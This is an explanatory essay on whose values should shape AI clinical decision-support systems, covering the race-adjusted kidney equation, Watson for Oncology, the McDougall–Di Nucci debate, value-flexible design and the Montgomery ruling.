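# Personal and Shared Values in AI Clinical Decision Support

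## What value judgements does a clinical decision-support system make?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians or patients a risk estimate, an alert, a ranking of options or a recommendation about care. Clinicians have used such software since the 1980s, as Sutton, Pincock and colleagues note in *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (2020), and much of it now runs inside the electronic medical record. These systems range from a few lines of arithmetic to language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Any system that recommends something has to weigh outcomes against each other, such as a missed cancer against a needless biopsy, or a longer life against an easier one. Different weights can produce different advice for the same patient. The weights could come from the patient, the clinician using the system, or an agreement among the people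 it serves, but quite often nobody has chosen them deliberately.

### The main kinds of system

Alerts are probably the kind of decision support that clinicians see most often. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* lists flu shot reminders, drug interaction warnings, and signals that a patient is starting to deteriorate. Clinicians who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

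Risk scores combine a few measurements into one number, such as the chance of a disease or an estimate of how well an organ works. Image classifiers sort scans into categories. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes neural networks that sort brain scans into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Radiology accounts for nearly three-quarters of the more than 1,000 AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). Ranking systems order treatments or, as in the tools that *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026) reviews, possible diagnoses. Language models answer in prose and will respond to any case a clinician can type in.

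The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in January and February, found that 72% of the US physicians surveyed reported using at least one AI tool in their practice. Much of that use is for paperwork. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, but 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, which is already close to advice.

### Probability and utility

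*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) uses medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s, to explain where values enter clinical decisions. The method gives each possible outcome a probability, which is how likely it is, and a utility, which is how good or bad it is to someone. The analyst lists the available choices and the possible outcomes of each. For each choice, the analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the products, then picks the choice with the highest total.

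Suppose an operation cures a chronic illness 95 times in 100 and kills the patient the other 5 times. If full health is rated 1 and death 0, the operation's expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Whether to operate then depends on how the patient rates life with the illness, which no surgical trial can determine. A patient who finds the illness a nuisance and rates life with it at 0.98 should decline, while one who is miserable and rates it at 0.80 should go ahead, even though the surgeon's statistics are the same for both. A system that recommends the operation to both has assumed a utility for life with the illness on their behalf, even if its designers never wrote one down.

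A system can avoid some of this by displaying only the 5%, which leaves the weighing to the reader. An alarm can't do that, because it either sounds or stays silent. Hildt describes one that researchers built for the emergency line in Copenhagen. It analyses calls as they come in and warns the dispatcher when the caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls it caught more arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster, but a smaller share of its alarms was correct. If an arrest is missed, the patient may die, while a false alarm can send an ambulance to someone who does not need it and leave someone else waiting. The alarm's decision threshold, the probability above which a system recommends acting, determines how many false alarms are accepted to avoid one missed arrest.

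In a randomised trial with live calls, the alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised, and the dispatchers seem to have largely ignored them. Nobody has studied why, but Hildt suggests the number of false alarms and the lack of any explanation with the alerts as possible reasons.

### Where values enter a kidney equation

The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) is an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Measuring filtration directly is more accurate but much harder. Doctors use the estimate to diagnose and stage chronic kidney disease, decide who can receive or donate a kidney, and reduce the doses of many drugs. Yu and colleagues chose eGFR as an example because it is so simple. People had to make value judgements at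 every step of building it, even though it is a regression equation that hardly counts as AI.

Most of the volunteers whose data produced the original equations were Black or White, so nobody knew how accurate the equations would be for anyone else. An older formula for kidney function, Cockcroft-Gault, was derived from data on 249 White men and has guided drug doses for nearly five decades. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for its replacement only this June.

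The designers also aimed to match directly measured filtration, and had to decide how close was close enough. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) applies the convention that an equation is acceptable for many purposes if 80 to 90% of its estimates fall within 30% of the measured value. An acceptable equation can therefore be off by more than 30% for as many as one patient in five. Accepting these errors may well be sensible because it spares everybody the full measurement, but the errors still affect particular patients.

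The main dispute was over the choice of inputs. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured filtration, and in 1999 researchers added an adjustment that raised Black patients' estimated filtration. Some of those studies included few Black patients, according to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The stated aim was accuracy, but in the clinic the adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and referral for transplant. Hospitals began to challenge the adjustment openly in 2020, and some deleted it. Inker and colleagues tested the equation with the adjustment deleted, along with a new equation refitted without race, on 4,050 people whose filtration researchers had measured directly. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute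 per 1.73 square metres of body surface.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Same equation, adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Removing race from the equation changed how its error is distributed between groups. The refitted equation is about as inaccurate for Black patients as the old one, but in the opposite direction, and the gap in error between Black patients and others has more than doubled. When Inker and colleagues varied the proportion of Black participants in the data, the gap stayed the same, but each group's share of the error changed.

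Statistics alone can't settle whether the new row is better than the old one, because someone has to decide which errors are worse, and for whom. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can cut a drug dose that the patient needed or rule out a willing donor. In this case a national task force decided. Its report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021), recommended the refitted equation for every US laboratory because it left race out, drew on diverse data, was available immediately, and had possible harms that did not fall disproportionately on any one group. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* (2022) recounts that the task force weighed six attributes over ten months, including consequences for care and patient-centredness as well as agreement with measured filtration.

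There is a serious case against the decision. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) cites work by Hsu and colleagues, who found that leaving race out of creatinine equations led to larger bias and systematic misclassification. But both research teams also found that measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the problem. Equations that use both markers and omit race were more accurate, with smaller differences between the groups, so part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and fairness came from a lack of better measurements. The task force asked for wider use of the cystatin C test.

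The last step is applying cut-offs, which divide a gradual decline in kidney function into stages for medical care. An eGFR below 60 is enough for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and cut-offs at 45 and 30 mark more advanced stages. A shift of three or four units is small compared with the 30% margin of error, but it can change the diagnosis of a patient near a cut-off.

A US transplant network policy that took effect on January 5, 2023 required hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the race-based kidney function equation had held back, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. More than 21,000 people were credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time, AP reports. Transplants for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change, with no significant change for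 other patients. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction, possibly because some centres had fewer resources for searching old records. Health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity*, so two hospitals could still calculate different kidney function from the same blood sample.

### One boy, three letters

Value judgements are much harder to find in a language model than in an equation, which has terms that a critic can point to. According to Yu and colleagues, they enter the model when developers choose its training text, when hired contractors write example answers, and when raters rank its outputs so that further training can favour the ones they prefer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI used a team of only about 40 contractors. This process gives the model default values, which are the priorities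 its advice reflects when nobody has specified what the patient wants. Anyone who writes the prompt can then shift the advice away from those defaults.

Their example is a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaks at 8 nanograms per millilitre, which is low by the US cutoff of 10 but normal in the many countries that use 7. He has no relevant mutation, and his bone age is 15. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare adverse effects and little or no gain in adult height. The boy might think even a chance of 2 centimetres is worth it, but his endocrinologist might disagree, and his insurer might judge the trade-off differently from both of them.

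In May 2024 Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case in three separate sessions, assigning it a different role each time. As a paediatric endocrinologist, it wrote to the insurer strongly recommending that treatment start as soon as possible. As the insurer's representative, it wrote back refusing to pay. As the parents, it wrote the boy a loving letter explaining that his hormone levels were normal and the treatment was an unnecessary risk.

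This demonstration used an older model and supports weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from it. Harvard Magazine describes GPT-4 as assessing the case from each perspective and reaching a different judgement. In the actual prompts, however, GPT-4 was instructed to seek approval as the endocrinologist and to discourage the son as his parents, so the conclusions of two of the three letters were fixed in advance. Only the prompt for the insurer's representative left the conclusion open. Three letters also can't show how often a model's judgement would change with the perspective it is given, and newer models would need to be tested separately.

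The letters differ in more than their values. The endocrinologist's letter presents a bone age of 15 as evidence that the window for treatment is closing, while the insurer's letter presents it as a sign of normal growth. Both cite clinical guidelines, but they reach opposite conclusions. In a proper decision analysis, changing the utilities does not change the probabilities. Here the account of the evidence changed along with the role, and a reader who saw only one letter would not be able to see this change.

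### Principles, and who supplies the weights

Medical ethics usually groups considerations like these under four principles. Autonomy means respecting people's right to make informed decisions about their own care. Beneficence means doing the patient good, and nonmaleficence means avoiding harm. Justice means distributing benefits and burdens fairly. In the boy's case, autonomy concerns his wish to be taller, beneficence concerns the possible gain in height, nonmaleficence concerns the injections and their risks, and justice concerns the other patients on whom the insurer could spend the money. The principles have no set weights, so two people can accept all four and still disagree about whether to treat him.

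In ordinary practice, the weights are supposed to come from a conversation between patient and clinician. In shared decision-making, the two choose together, based on the evidence and the patient's values. "Shared" refers to the process, and few other people may hold the patient's values. The conversation matters most for a preference-sensitive decision, a choice between medically reasonable options where the best one depends on what the patient cares about. Yu and colleagues contrast the 14-year-old with an 8-year-old who has a damaged growth hormone gene and almost none of the hormone. Treating the younger boy is uncontroversial, whereas the decision for the older one depends heavily on how much 2 centimetres matter to him.

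Software can pre-empt that conversation, since its recommendation may already reflect a weighing of the options. Hildt points out that people who cannot see how a system reached its output can only decide whether to rely on it, which is a poor basis for choosing together. Other judgements cannot be discussed with each patient. Nobody can ask a caller's unconscious husband for his view on false alarms, and a laboratory needs one equation for all its samples.

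That leaves three possible sources for the weights. Two are the patient, who lives with the outcome, and the clinician, who answers for the decision and has seen how such decisions turn out. The third is a set of shared values, drawn from a profession, the public or a group of stakeholders such as the kidney task force, and meant to apply to everyone the system serves. An insurer has a claim only as one stakeholder in such a group. Yu and colleagues want deployed models to reflect patients' values and goals, but they consider it unresolved whose values should govern a model's behaviour in clinical care.

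## Why let the patient's own values drive the recommendation?

The patient has the most obvious claim of the three, and is often the only person who knows what they would give up to avoid a side effect. Much of the debate about whether software should take its weights from patients began with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that systems like it threatened patients' autonomy. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in the same journal that she had misunderstood what the system did.

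### How Watson for Oncology ranked treatments

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) describes how Watson for Oncology took details such as age, type and stage of cancer, test results and other illnesses from the patient's medical record. A doctor checked the details and added anything missing. The system then ranked treatments using its training by oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, along with more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It marked recommended treatments green, those worth considering amber, and those not recommended red.

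The system ranked its list of treatments using statistics on disease-free survival, which is how long patients live after treatment without signs of the cancer. Doctors could look up side effects, such as vomiting and anaemia, and read the published evidence for each treatment. Hospitals could adapt the system to local guidelines and to the drugs available in their country, but the patient's own goals did not affect the list.

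McDougall describes the value behind this ranking as maximising lifespan, but the ranking is by disease-free survival, which is not quite the same. A treatment can delay a cancer's return without making the patient live any longer, so the ranking can favour it over an easier treatment after which people live just as long. Some patients would accept the harder treatment because months without cancer matter a lot to them, and others would not. If anything, this helps her case, since the ranking reflected a more specific priority than long life.

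### McDougall's case for value-flexible design

McDougall starts from the ideal of shared decision-making, which implies that the best treatment for one patient may be wrong for another with the same disease. One person with terminal cancer may choose palliative care, which aims at comfort, and another may choose more chemotherapy, without either making a medical mistake.

Watson would have given both patients the same ranking. McDougall objects that its values were both generic and hidden. Nothing about the system encouraged doctors and patients to notice that the ranking reflected a value judgement. They could easily believe that the computer had worked out the right treatment, when it had only ranked treatments by how long they keep cancer away. She fears a return to the paternalism of "doctor knows best", with a computer in the doctor's place.

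McDougall thinks the patient's values should drive the ranking itself. Doctor and patient could instead bring those values in when they discuss the finished list, but she considers that too late, because a patient who can only react to the list has a secondary role in their own care.

She says little about why the order of events matters so much, but an example helps. Suppose a pianist has a cancer for which the treatment with the best disease-free survival often damages the nerves in the hands. A slightly less effective drug, which rarely does this, is in the amber section. If the consultation starts from the list, the pianist has to explain to her oncologist why she wants a drug that the computer rated lower. If it starts from her priorities, the drug that spares her hands may be at the top, even though the clinical facts are the same, and anyone who thinks she should risk the nerve damage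 has to argue for it.

McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design, in which systems can take in different values and let each patient's own values drive the recommendation. She contrasts this with value-sensitive design, a method for building stakeholders' values into a technology that has mostly focused on values people share. Her precedent is an urban planning simulation that Borning and colleagues built for bitter disputes over development. They decided that it should not favour any group's values in advance. Each group could state what mattered most to it and judge the plans on that basis.

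She also sees an opportunity, because a system that requires the patient's goals as input could prompt a conversation that often doesn't happen. She cites Couët and colleagues, who found that few health care providers consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and that even fewer adjust care to patients' preferences.

McDougall does not settle how to build such a system, including how it would keep up with priorities that change during an illness and what it should do when doctor and patient disagree. Language models have since made a crude version easy to write. One prompt in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tells the model to recommend less aggressive, symptom-focused care for patients who put quality of life first and more aggressive care for those who put longevity first.

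In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the healthcare data assets of Watson Health, the business behind the product, to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The list of assets in AIwire's *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors* (2022) does not mention Watson for Oncology. One commentator told TechTarget that the business could not recover from setbacks caused by early missteps, especially in cancer care.

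The argument also applies to systems other than Watson. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, gives the example of DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses for people with diabetes. It aims for good control of blood glucose, but doing so can push a patient's glucose dangerously low. Some patients would accept looser control to avoid these episodes.

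### Is advice different from a decision?

McDougall's argument about Watson would apply just as well to a spreadsheet that sorted treatments by survival. Di Nucci (2019) complains in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that she makes Watson sound more threatening than it is by calling it AI when it is only machine learning, but this matters little to her argument.

His more important objection is that Watson only gave advice, and the oncologist still made the decision with the patient. Di Nucci thinks respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence for it. This is plausible in many cases. Patients don't help read their own scans, and nobody thinks this violates their autonomy.

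Di Nucci adds that doctors already pressure patients through the way they give advice, so people should have worried about this long before Watson. Hatherley similarly argues that a textbook recommending tight glucose control over avoiding low blood sugar contains the same value judgement as the insulin software. He also says that doctors differ in how sure they must be before diagnosing an illness, much as classifiers differ in the decision thresholds that Birch and colleagues criticise. He concludes that the values in a system pose a negligible threat as long as the clinician knows what they are and discusses the options responsibly with the patient.

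Advice and decisions are different, but advice that ranks options is not like a scan report. A scan report describes what is in the body, while the best option also depends on what the patient wants. Watson offered both kinds of advice. Its links to published studies were evidence in Di Nucci's sense, but its colours ranked the treatments, which is already part of making a decision.

Hatherley's argument also depends heavily on the clinician knowing the system's values. A doctor who knows that green means the longest disease-free survival can try to correct for it, but McDougall complained that the system gave nobody a reason to notice. Even a doctor who notices will find it hard to correct for. Hospitals wanted a system like Watson because no oncologist can keep up with hundreds of journals, yet a doctor whose patient cares more about comfort has to reorder the list without the system's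 help.

McDougall accepts that ordinary consultations with doctors often fall short of shared decision-making, but she thinks new technology should aim to do better. Neither of them discusses the difference in scale. A doctor who always favours the most aggressive treatment affects only their own patients, who can ask another doctor. Software applies the same ranking rule in every hospital that uses it, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may get one based on the same ranking.

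Whether Watson's rankings reduced patients' autonomy depends on how oncologists used them, and neither McDougall nor Di Nucci offers evidence about that. If oncologists treated the list as one input among many, patients probably lost little autonomy, but if they usually chose the first green option, McDougall's worry was justified.

### Could software personalise care better than a busy doctor?

In another reply, Di Nucci accepts much of McDougall's standard, agreeing that Watson must take account of patients' values. He argues that machine learning is well placed to do this, certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He also says that a general argument about AI should not rest on the faults of one version of one company's product.

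McDougall and Di Nucci are closer to agreement than the tone of their exchange suggests. In her response, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), McDougall rejects Di Nucci's description of her argument as "technoapocalyptic" and repeats that systems like Watson create opportunities as well as risks. They still disagree about how to get the benefits. Di Nucci expects personalisation to come from computing power and large amounts of data, while McDougall thinks designers have to build it in deliberately.

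McDougall has the stronger argument. Personalised medicine mostly means fitting treatment to a patient's genes, test results and history. More data of this kind improves the estimates of probability in a decision, but it does not supply the patient's utilities. A system trained on a million records might estimate very accurately the chance that a drug will damage the pianist's hands, but those records would not show how much she would mind. Finding that out requires asking her or guessing from other information about her. Di Nucci may be right that software can do this better than a tired oncologist with ten minutes, but in 2019 this was a prediction, and Watson's ranking was not an example of software doing so.

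### Can a ranking be free of values?

Di Nucci ends by worrying that including the patient's point of view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and "not purely medical", so that doctor and patient could not responsibly base a shared decision on it. Earlier, he hopes that the supposed neutrality of algorithms might protect patients from doctors who push them towards an option, though he concedes in a footnote that programmers can build their own biases into software.

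Medical evidence alone can't always rank treatments. Suppose one treatment keeps a cancer away for a median of 30 months and leaves 30 in 100 patients with lasting nerve damage, while another keeps it away for a median of 27 months and leaves 3 in 100 with such damage. Trials can measure these outcomes, but they can't settle whether three more months without cancer are worth the extra risk of nerve damage, and the ranking depends on that judgment.

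The facts determine which of two treatments ranks higher only when one is at least as good as the other in every way that anyone cares about. Otherwise, someone has to choose the basis for the ranking. Alphabetical order would be neutral but useless. Even a table with no ranking, which comes closest to value-free advice, reflects someone's choice of which outcomes to include. Using the patient's values in the calculation therefore replaces other values that were already shaping the advice.

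Di Nucci's worry about opacity is harder to dismiss. If a single calculation combines the evidence with the patient's weights and produces only a ranking, neither doctor nor patient can tell why a treatment is in third place. It may have done poorly in trials, or the patient may have said that she hates hospitals. Watson's criterion was at least simple enough to state in a few words. The GPT-4 letters about the short 14-year-old are a warning, because the model's interpretation of his bone age changed with the role it was playing.

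Designers can avoid much of this by keeping the evidence separate from the weighing. Every patient with the same clinical details would get the same table of evidence, and the system would then apply the individual patient's weights in a second step that the doctor can see. The doctor could change a weight and see how the ranking of options changes, while the survival figures stay the same. This design would be value-flexible in McDougall's sense and would meet most of Di Nucci's concern. The separation is harder to guarantee with a language model, which can describe the evidence and weigh it in the same paragraph.

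### Effects on deciding and effects on acting

Both sides of this exchange treat autonomy as a single thing that a system either threatens or doesn't. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) divides it into parts, using the account in Pugh's *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2020). Pugh understands autonomy as self-government and distinguishes making one's own decisions from being able to act on them.

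The decisional dimension has a cognitive element, which concerns what people believe and understand about their options, and a reflective element, which concerns whether they endorse the desire that moves them. Pugh illustrates the reflective element with Jane, a drug addict who knows that her addiction will destroy her career and her marriage, values both, and keeps taking drugs. She understands her situation but feels alienated from the desire she acts on. The practical dimension covers what happens after a decision. People need freedom from forces that would stop them from acting, and they need the abilities that the action requires.

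On Pugh's procedural account, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how the person reached it, not on what they chose. A patient who refuses the treatment with the best chance of survival can therefore be fully autonomous, even if her doctor thinks she is making a mistake.

Debrabander and Mertes argue that the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, while the way it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. The pianist's case shows how both could happen. If she takes amber to mean that a drug is worse in every respect, she has a false belief about her options, and her choice will be less her own. She might instead understand the colours and decide to protect her hands, but be unable to act on that decision because the system has detailed evidence on survival but very little on nerve damage.

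These problems need different solutions. Removing the colours and stating what the list is sorted by would help patients decide, but would not supply missing evidence. Value-flexible design has the same limitation. A system can give nerve damage as much weight as the patient likes, but this won't help her if the trials did not measure it properly.

Debrabander and Mertes also propose testing a system's effect on autonomy by measuring value congruence, or whether the choice matches the patient's values. They borrow this measure from research on patient decision aids, tools that explain the options and help people work out what matters to them.

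A trial could test much of the dispute between McDougall and Di Nucci. Researchers could ask patients what matters to them before anybody sees a ranking, then assign some to consultations with a generic ranking and others to consultations without one. If a ranking is harmless as long as doctor and patient still talk, treatments should match patients' values about equally often in both groups. If discussing values only after the ranking appears pushes them aside, treatments should match less often in the group with the ranking. A third group could use a value-flexible system to test whether McDougall's remedy works.

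Value congruence measures the result of a decision, but part of McDougall's complaint is about who shaped it. A paternalistic doctor who never asks patients anything but happens to guess well would score very highly. Pugh quotes John Stuart Mill's view that a person's own way of living is best because it is their own, even if someone else could have planned a better one. The measure also needs a reliable record of what the patient values, and people's answers can change over time. Low congruence would therefore be good evidence that a system is undermining autonomy, while high congruence would be weaker evidence that it isn't.

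### Would the machine replace the conversation?

Hatherley took the threat much more seriously before writing the paper in which he calls it negligible. In his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), he agrees with McDougall that hidden values can push the patient's own values aside. But he thinks value-flexible design could be worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

He worries about what happens once a patient's values become input data. Some researchers have suggested predicting them from social media, but people's values change, and old data may no longer reflect them. Patients may come to trust the system's account of what they want over their own. Doctors may accept that account over what the patient tells them, or assume that a recommendation fits the patient because the system is supposed to be personalised. A doctor who has the patient's values on a screen may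 also skip the demanding work of learning them by talking to the patient.

Hatherley would rather change what clinicians do than change the technology. Developers and clinicians would identify the values built into a system, and clinicians would explain them to the patient. He also suggests keeping the system's recommendation out of the discussion until the last stage of a three-stage model of shared decision-making by Elwyn and colleagues. In the first stage, choice talk, the doctor explains that there is a choice to make. Option talk covers the benefits and harms of each treatment. In decision talk, the doctor draws out the patient's preferences and helps them choose.

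The best reply is that most of these dangers come from predicting a patient's values, which value-flexible design does not require. A system can instead have the doctor and patient enter what matters most to the patient before it ranks any options, which gives them a reason to have the conversation that Hatherley wants to protect. McDougall made a similar suggestion, that software could prompt people to discuss treatment goals. *Respecting Human Autonomy in Critical Care Clinical Decision Support* proposes a related idea, a conversational system that helps physicians consider trade-offs between values.

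Hatherley's alternative also doesn't give the pianist a list that suits her. Telling her that the list is sorted by disease-free survival only warns her that it may not suit her. Delaying the list is a good idea whichever kind of system the doctor uses. But once the patient has explained what she cares about, it would be odd to show her a ranking that ignores it.

The reply doesn't completely remove the danger. In a busy clinic, "what matters most to you?" can easily become three boxes that a receptionist asks the patient to tick in the waiting room. A doctor who then sees a personalised ranking might be less inclined to ask further questions than one who sees an openly generic ranking. Whether this happens will depend on how much time doctors have and how the software presents the patient's answers. The length and content of consultations would be worth measuring alongside value congruence.

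Hatherley has since changed his mind about part of this. His thesis argues that clinicians must tell patients when they use a system to recommend treatment, but his later paper rejects any such duty. He worries that disclosure would give clinicians, hospitals and developers a way to avoid blame for using systems badly.

### The particular patient in law

British law already requires doctors to consider what the individual patient cares about. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire in 1999. Women with diabetes are more likely to have large babies, and in a vaginal delivery they have a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck, according to the court's press summary. Her doctor did not warn her of this risk because, according to the Legal Action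 Group's summary, she thought most women who heard about it would choose a caesarean, and she did not think that was in their interests. The delivery had complications, and the baby was born with serious disabilities.

The doctor had weighed a caesarean against the risk of a difficult birth on her patient's behalf, without giving the patient information that might have led her to weigh them differently. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternative treatments. According to a case note by the barristers' chambers Serjeants' Inn (2016), a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the same situation, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that it would probably matter to this particular patient.

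Under the second half of the test, a doctor who knows that the patient is a pianist has to mention a small risk of numb fingertips, even if it might not matter much to most people with her cancer. According to UKSC Blog's summary of the judgment, percentages alone cannot determine how significant a risk is, and the doctor must talk with the patient in order to advise her. Doctors can withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient, but the court warned them not to abuse this exception.

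A ranking by disease-free survival cannot meet this duty, because it contains nothing about the individual patient's concerns. But the duty falls on the doctor and governs what the doctor tells and asks the patient, not how software ranks treatments. A hospital could use a generic ranking and still comply, as long as its doctors discussed the risks and alternatives properly, much as Di Nucci and Hatherley recommend. *Montgomery* therefore supports McDougall's premise that the individual patient's values matter, without requiring the kind of system she wants. *Montgomery* would also be a problem for a value-flexible system that guessed a patient's values from her records, if her doctor took the guess as a reason not to ask her.

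## Why build in values that stakeholders share?

The pianist's own values can settle which cancer drug she should take, because she is the one who will live with numb fingers or an earlier relapse. But when two patients need a kidney and only one is available, both want it, and even a system with perfect information about each patient's values would need some other reason to choose between them. This is probably the best argument for shared values. Other arguments appeal to consistency, public scrutiny, the need for defaults, and autonomy itself. All of them face the objection that shared values are usually the majority's, so building them in overrides everybody else.

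### Patients who compete for the same care

Harvard Magazine reports that Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, compares the present moment in medical AI to the invention of battlefield triage in the Napoleonic era. Triage, the practice of deciding who gets treated first, put survival ahead of military rank. A wounded general's own values would presumably have favoured him, so the rule had to come from somewhere other than the individual patients. It helped the patients with the least power.

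Competition between patients for care is harder to see in software that advises one person at a time. *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, 2025) discusses Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with dangerous flare-ups. Aerial estimates the risk of a flare-up and gives advice that ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. An app that sent people to the doctor at every slight symptom might suit an anxious user, but it would fill appointments that other patients need.

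Designers can sometimes avoid choosing between people's values. In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024) describe McDougall's value-flexible design as a way to bypass value conflicts. A navigation aid for people with dementia, for example, could have one setting for users who put safety first and another for those who put independence first. But this doesn't work when two patients need the same kidney, because any setting that favours one patient counts against the other.

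The majority objection is weak against having a shared rule at all for allocating kidneys, since any allocation leaves someone without one, but it is much stronger against particular rules. If most people think heavy drinkers deserve lower priority, a rule taken from an opinion poll would put every heavy drinker at a disadvantage for as long as it lasted. That is a reason to limit which patient characteristics a majority can use in a rule.

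### Consistency and scrutiny

Justice seems to require that two patients with the same need and the same claim get the same answer, but people are not very consistent even with their own earlier answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. When the same pair of patients came up again, participants changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. A rule fixed in advance would not vary from one day to the next, but it would also miss any changes that came from thinking the question through, which Keswani and colleagues distinguish from noise.

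This argument works for places in a queue, but not for most preference-sensitive decisions. Two people with the same tumour who want different things from treatment differ in the way that matters. Giving them both the same drug for consistency gives everyone what suits most people, which is the basis of the majority objection.

Common rules are also easier to inspect and contest. Critics of the race adjustment in the kidney equation could point to a term that affected every Black patient, and they eventually got it removed. If each clinic had used its own private weights, the pattern would have been much harder to find. But a common rule can still be obscure. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, note that committees often set the priorities of working kidney exchanges in an opaque, ad hoc way.

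Being able to read a rule doesn't help a minority much if nobody has to listen to its complaints. For *Cautious optimism* (2025), Townsend, Hodge and colleagues collected the views of 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. To prompt discussion, they described DAISY, a prototype that guides emergency patients through triage on a tablet. Every participant worried about some kind of social harm from medical AI, and their worries included a poor fit with people's values. Participants mainly held regulators responsible for dealing with it. The researchers chose participants to get a wide range of views, so the study can't show how common these worries are.

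### Defaults for people who have stated no values

A system needs some weights for outcomes before anyone has told it what they value. Some patients are unconscious, some don't want to be asked, and nobody can state a preference about every possible outcome.

Web browsers had a similar problem with cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. Friedman, Kahn and Borning recount in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that browsers gained more cookie controls between 1995 and 1999, but a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. Asking about each cookie would not have solved the problem, because people who get too many requests for consent start to accept or refuse without thinking. A clinic that asked patients to weigh every side effect would probably get the same result. Many decisions will therefore depend on the system's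 defaults, and values with public support are a better basis for those defaults than whatever the developer happened to choose.

The majority objection is weakest here, as long as patients can replace the default with their own weights. To do that, they must know the default exists, and McDougall criticized Watson on this point. If patients know about the default and can replace it, she could accept this argument too, since it supports shared values only as a starting point.

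### Autonomy through shared rules

People can also exercise autonomy by helping to make the rules that govern them. A patient can't personally set the rules for allocating kidneys, so a say in them is the most control she could have. One way to give people a say is a citizens' jury, in which members of the public learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a conclusion. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon cite van der Veer and colleagues, who asked juries how much accuracy is worth losing to make an AI system explainable.

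The pianist could decide alone how to weigh survival against nerve damage in her own cancer treatment. If she only has a say and the public outvotes her, she loses control of that decision. Most patients will never even sit on a jury, and it is hard to see how someone else's participation makes them more autonomous. The argument therefore works well for collective decisions but poorly for individual ones.

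Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people form their values, and become able to act on them, through relationships with family, carers and communities. A project in Denmark suggests what this could mean for design. *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI* (Long, Novak and Walsh, 2025) describes how Cenci and colleagues brought together 41 people, including people with dementia, relatives, volunteers and health professionals, to help design an app that tracks the location of people with dementia. In a series of workshops, the group worked through conflicts between values such as safety and privacy. Someone in a workshop like this may work out what she values while talking to the others.

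A relational account of values supports deciding together more than it supports using the same weights for everyone. The values a woman has formed with her husband and daughter may be nothing like the public average. Minorities also form their values together, so the account gives the majority no special authority over them.

### How designers look for shared values

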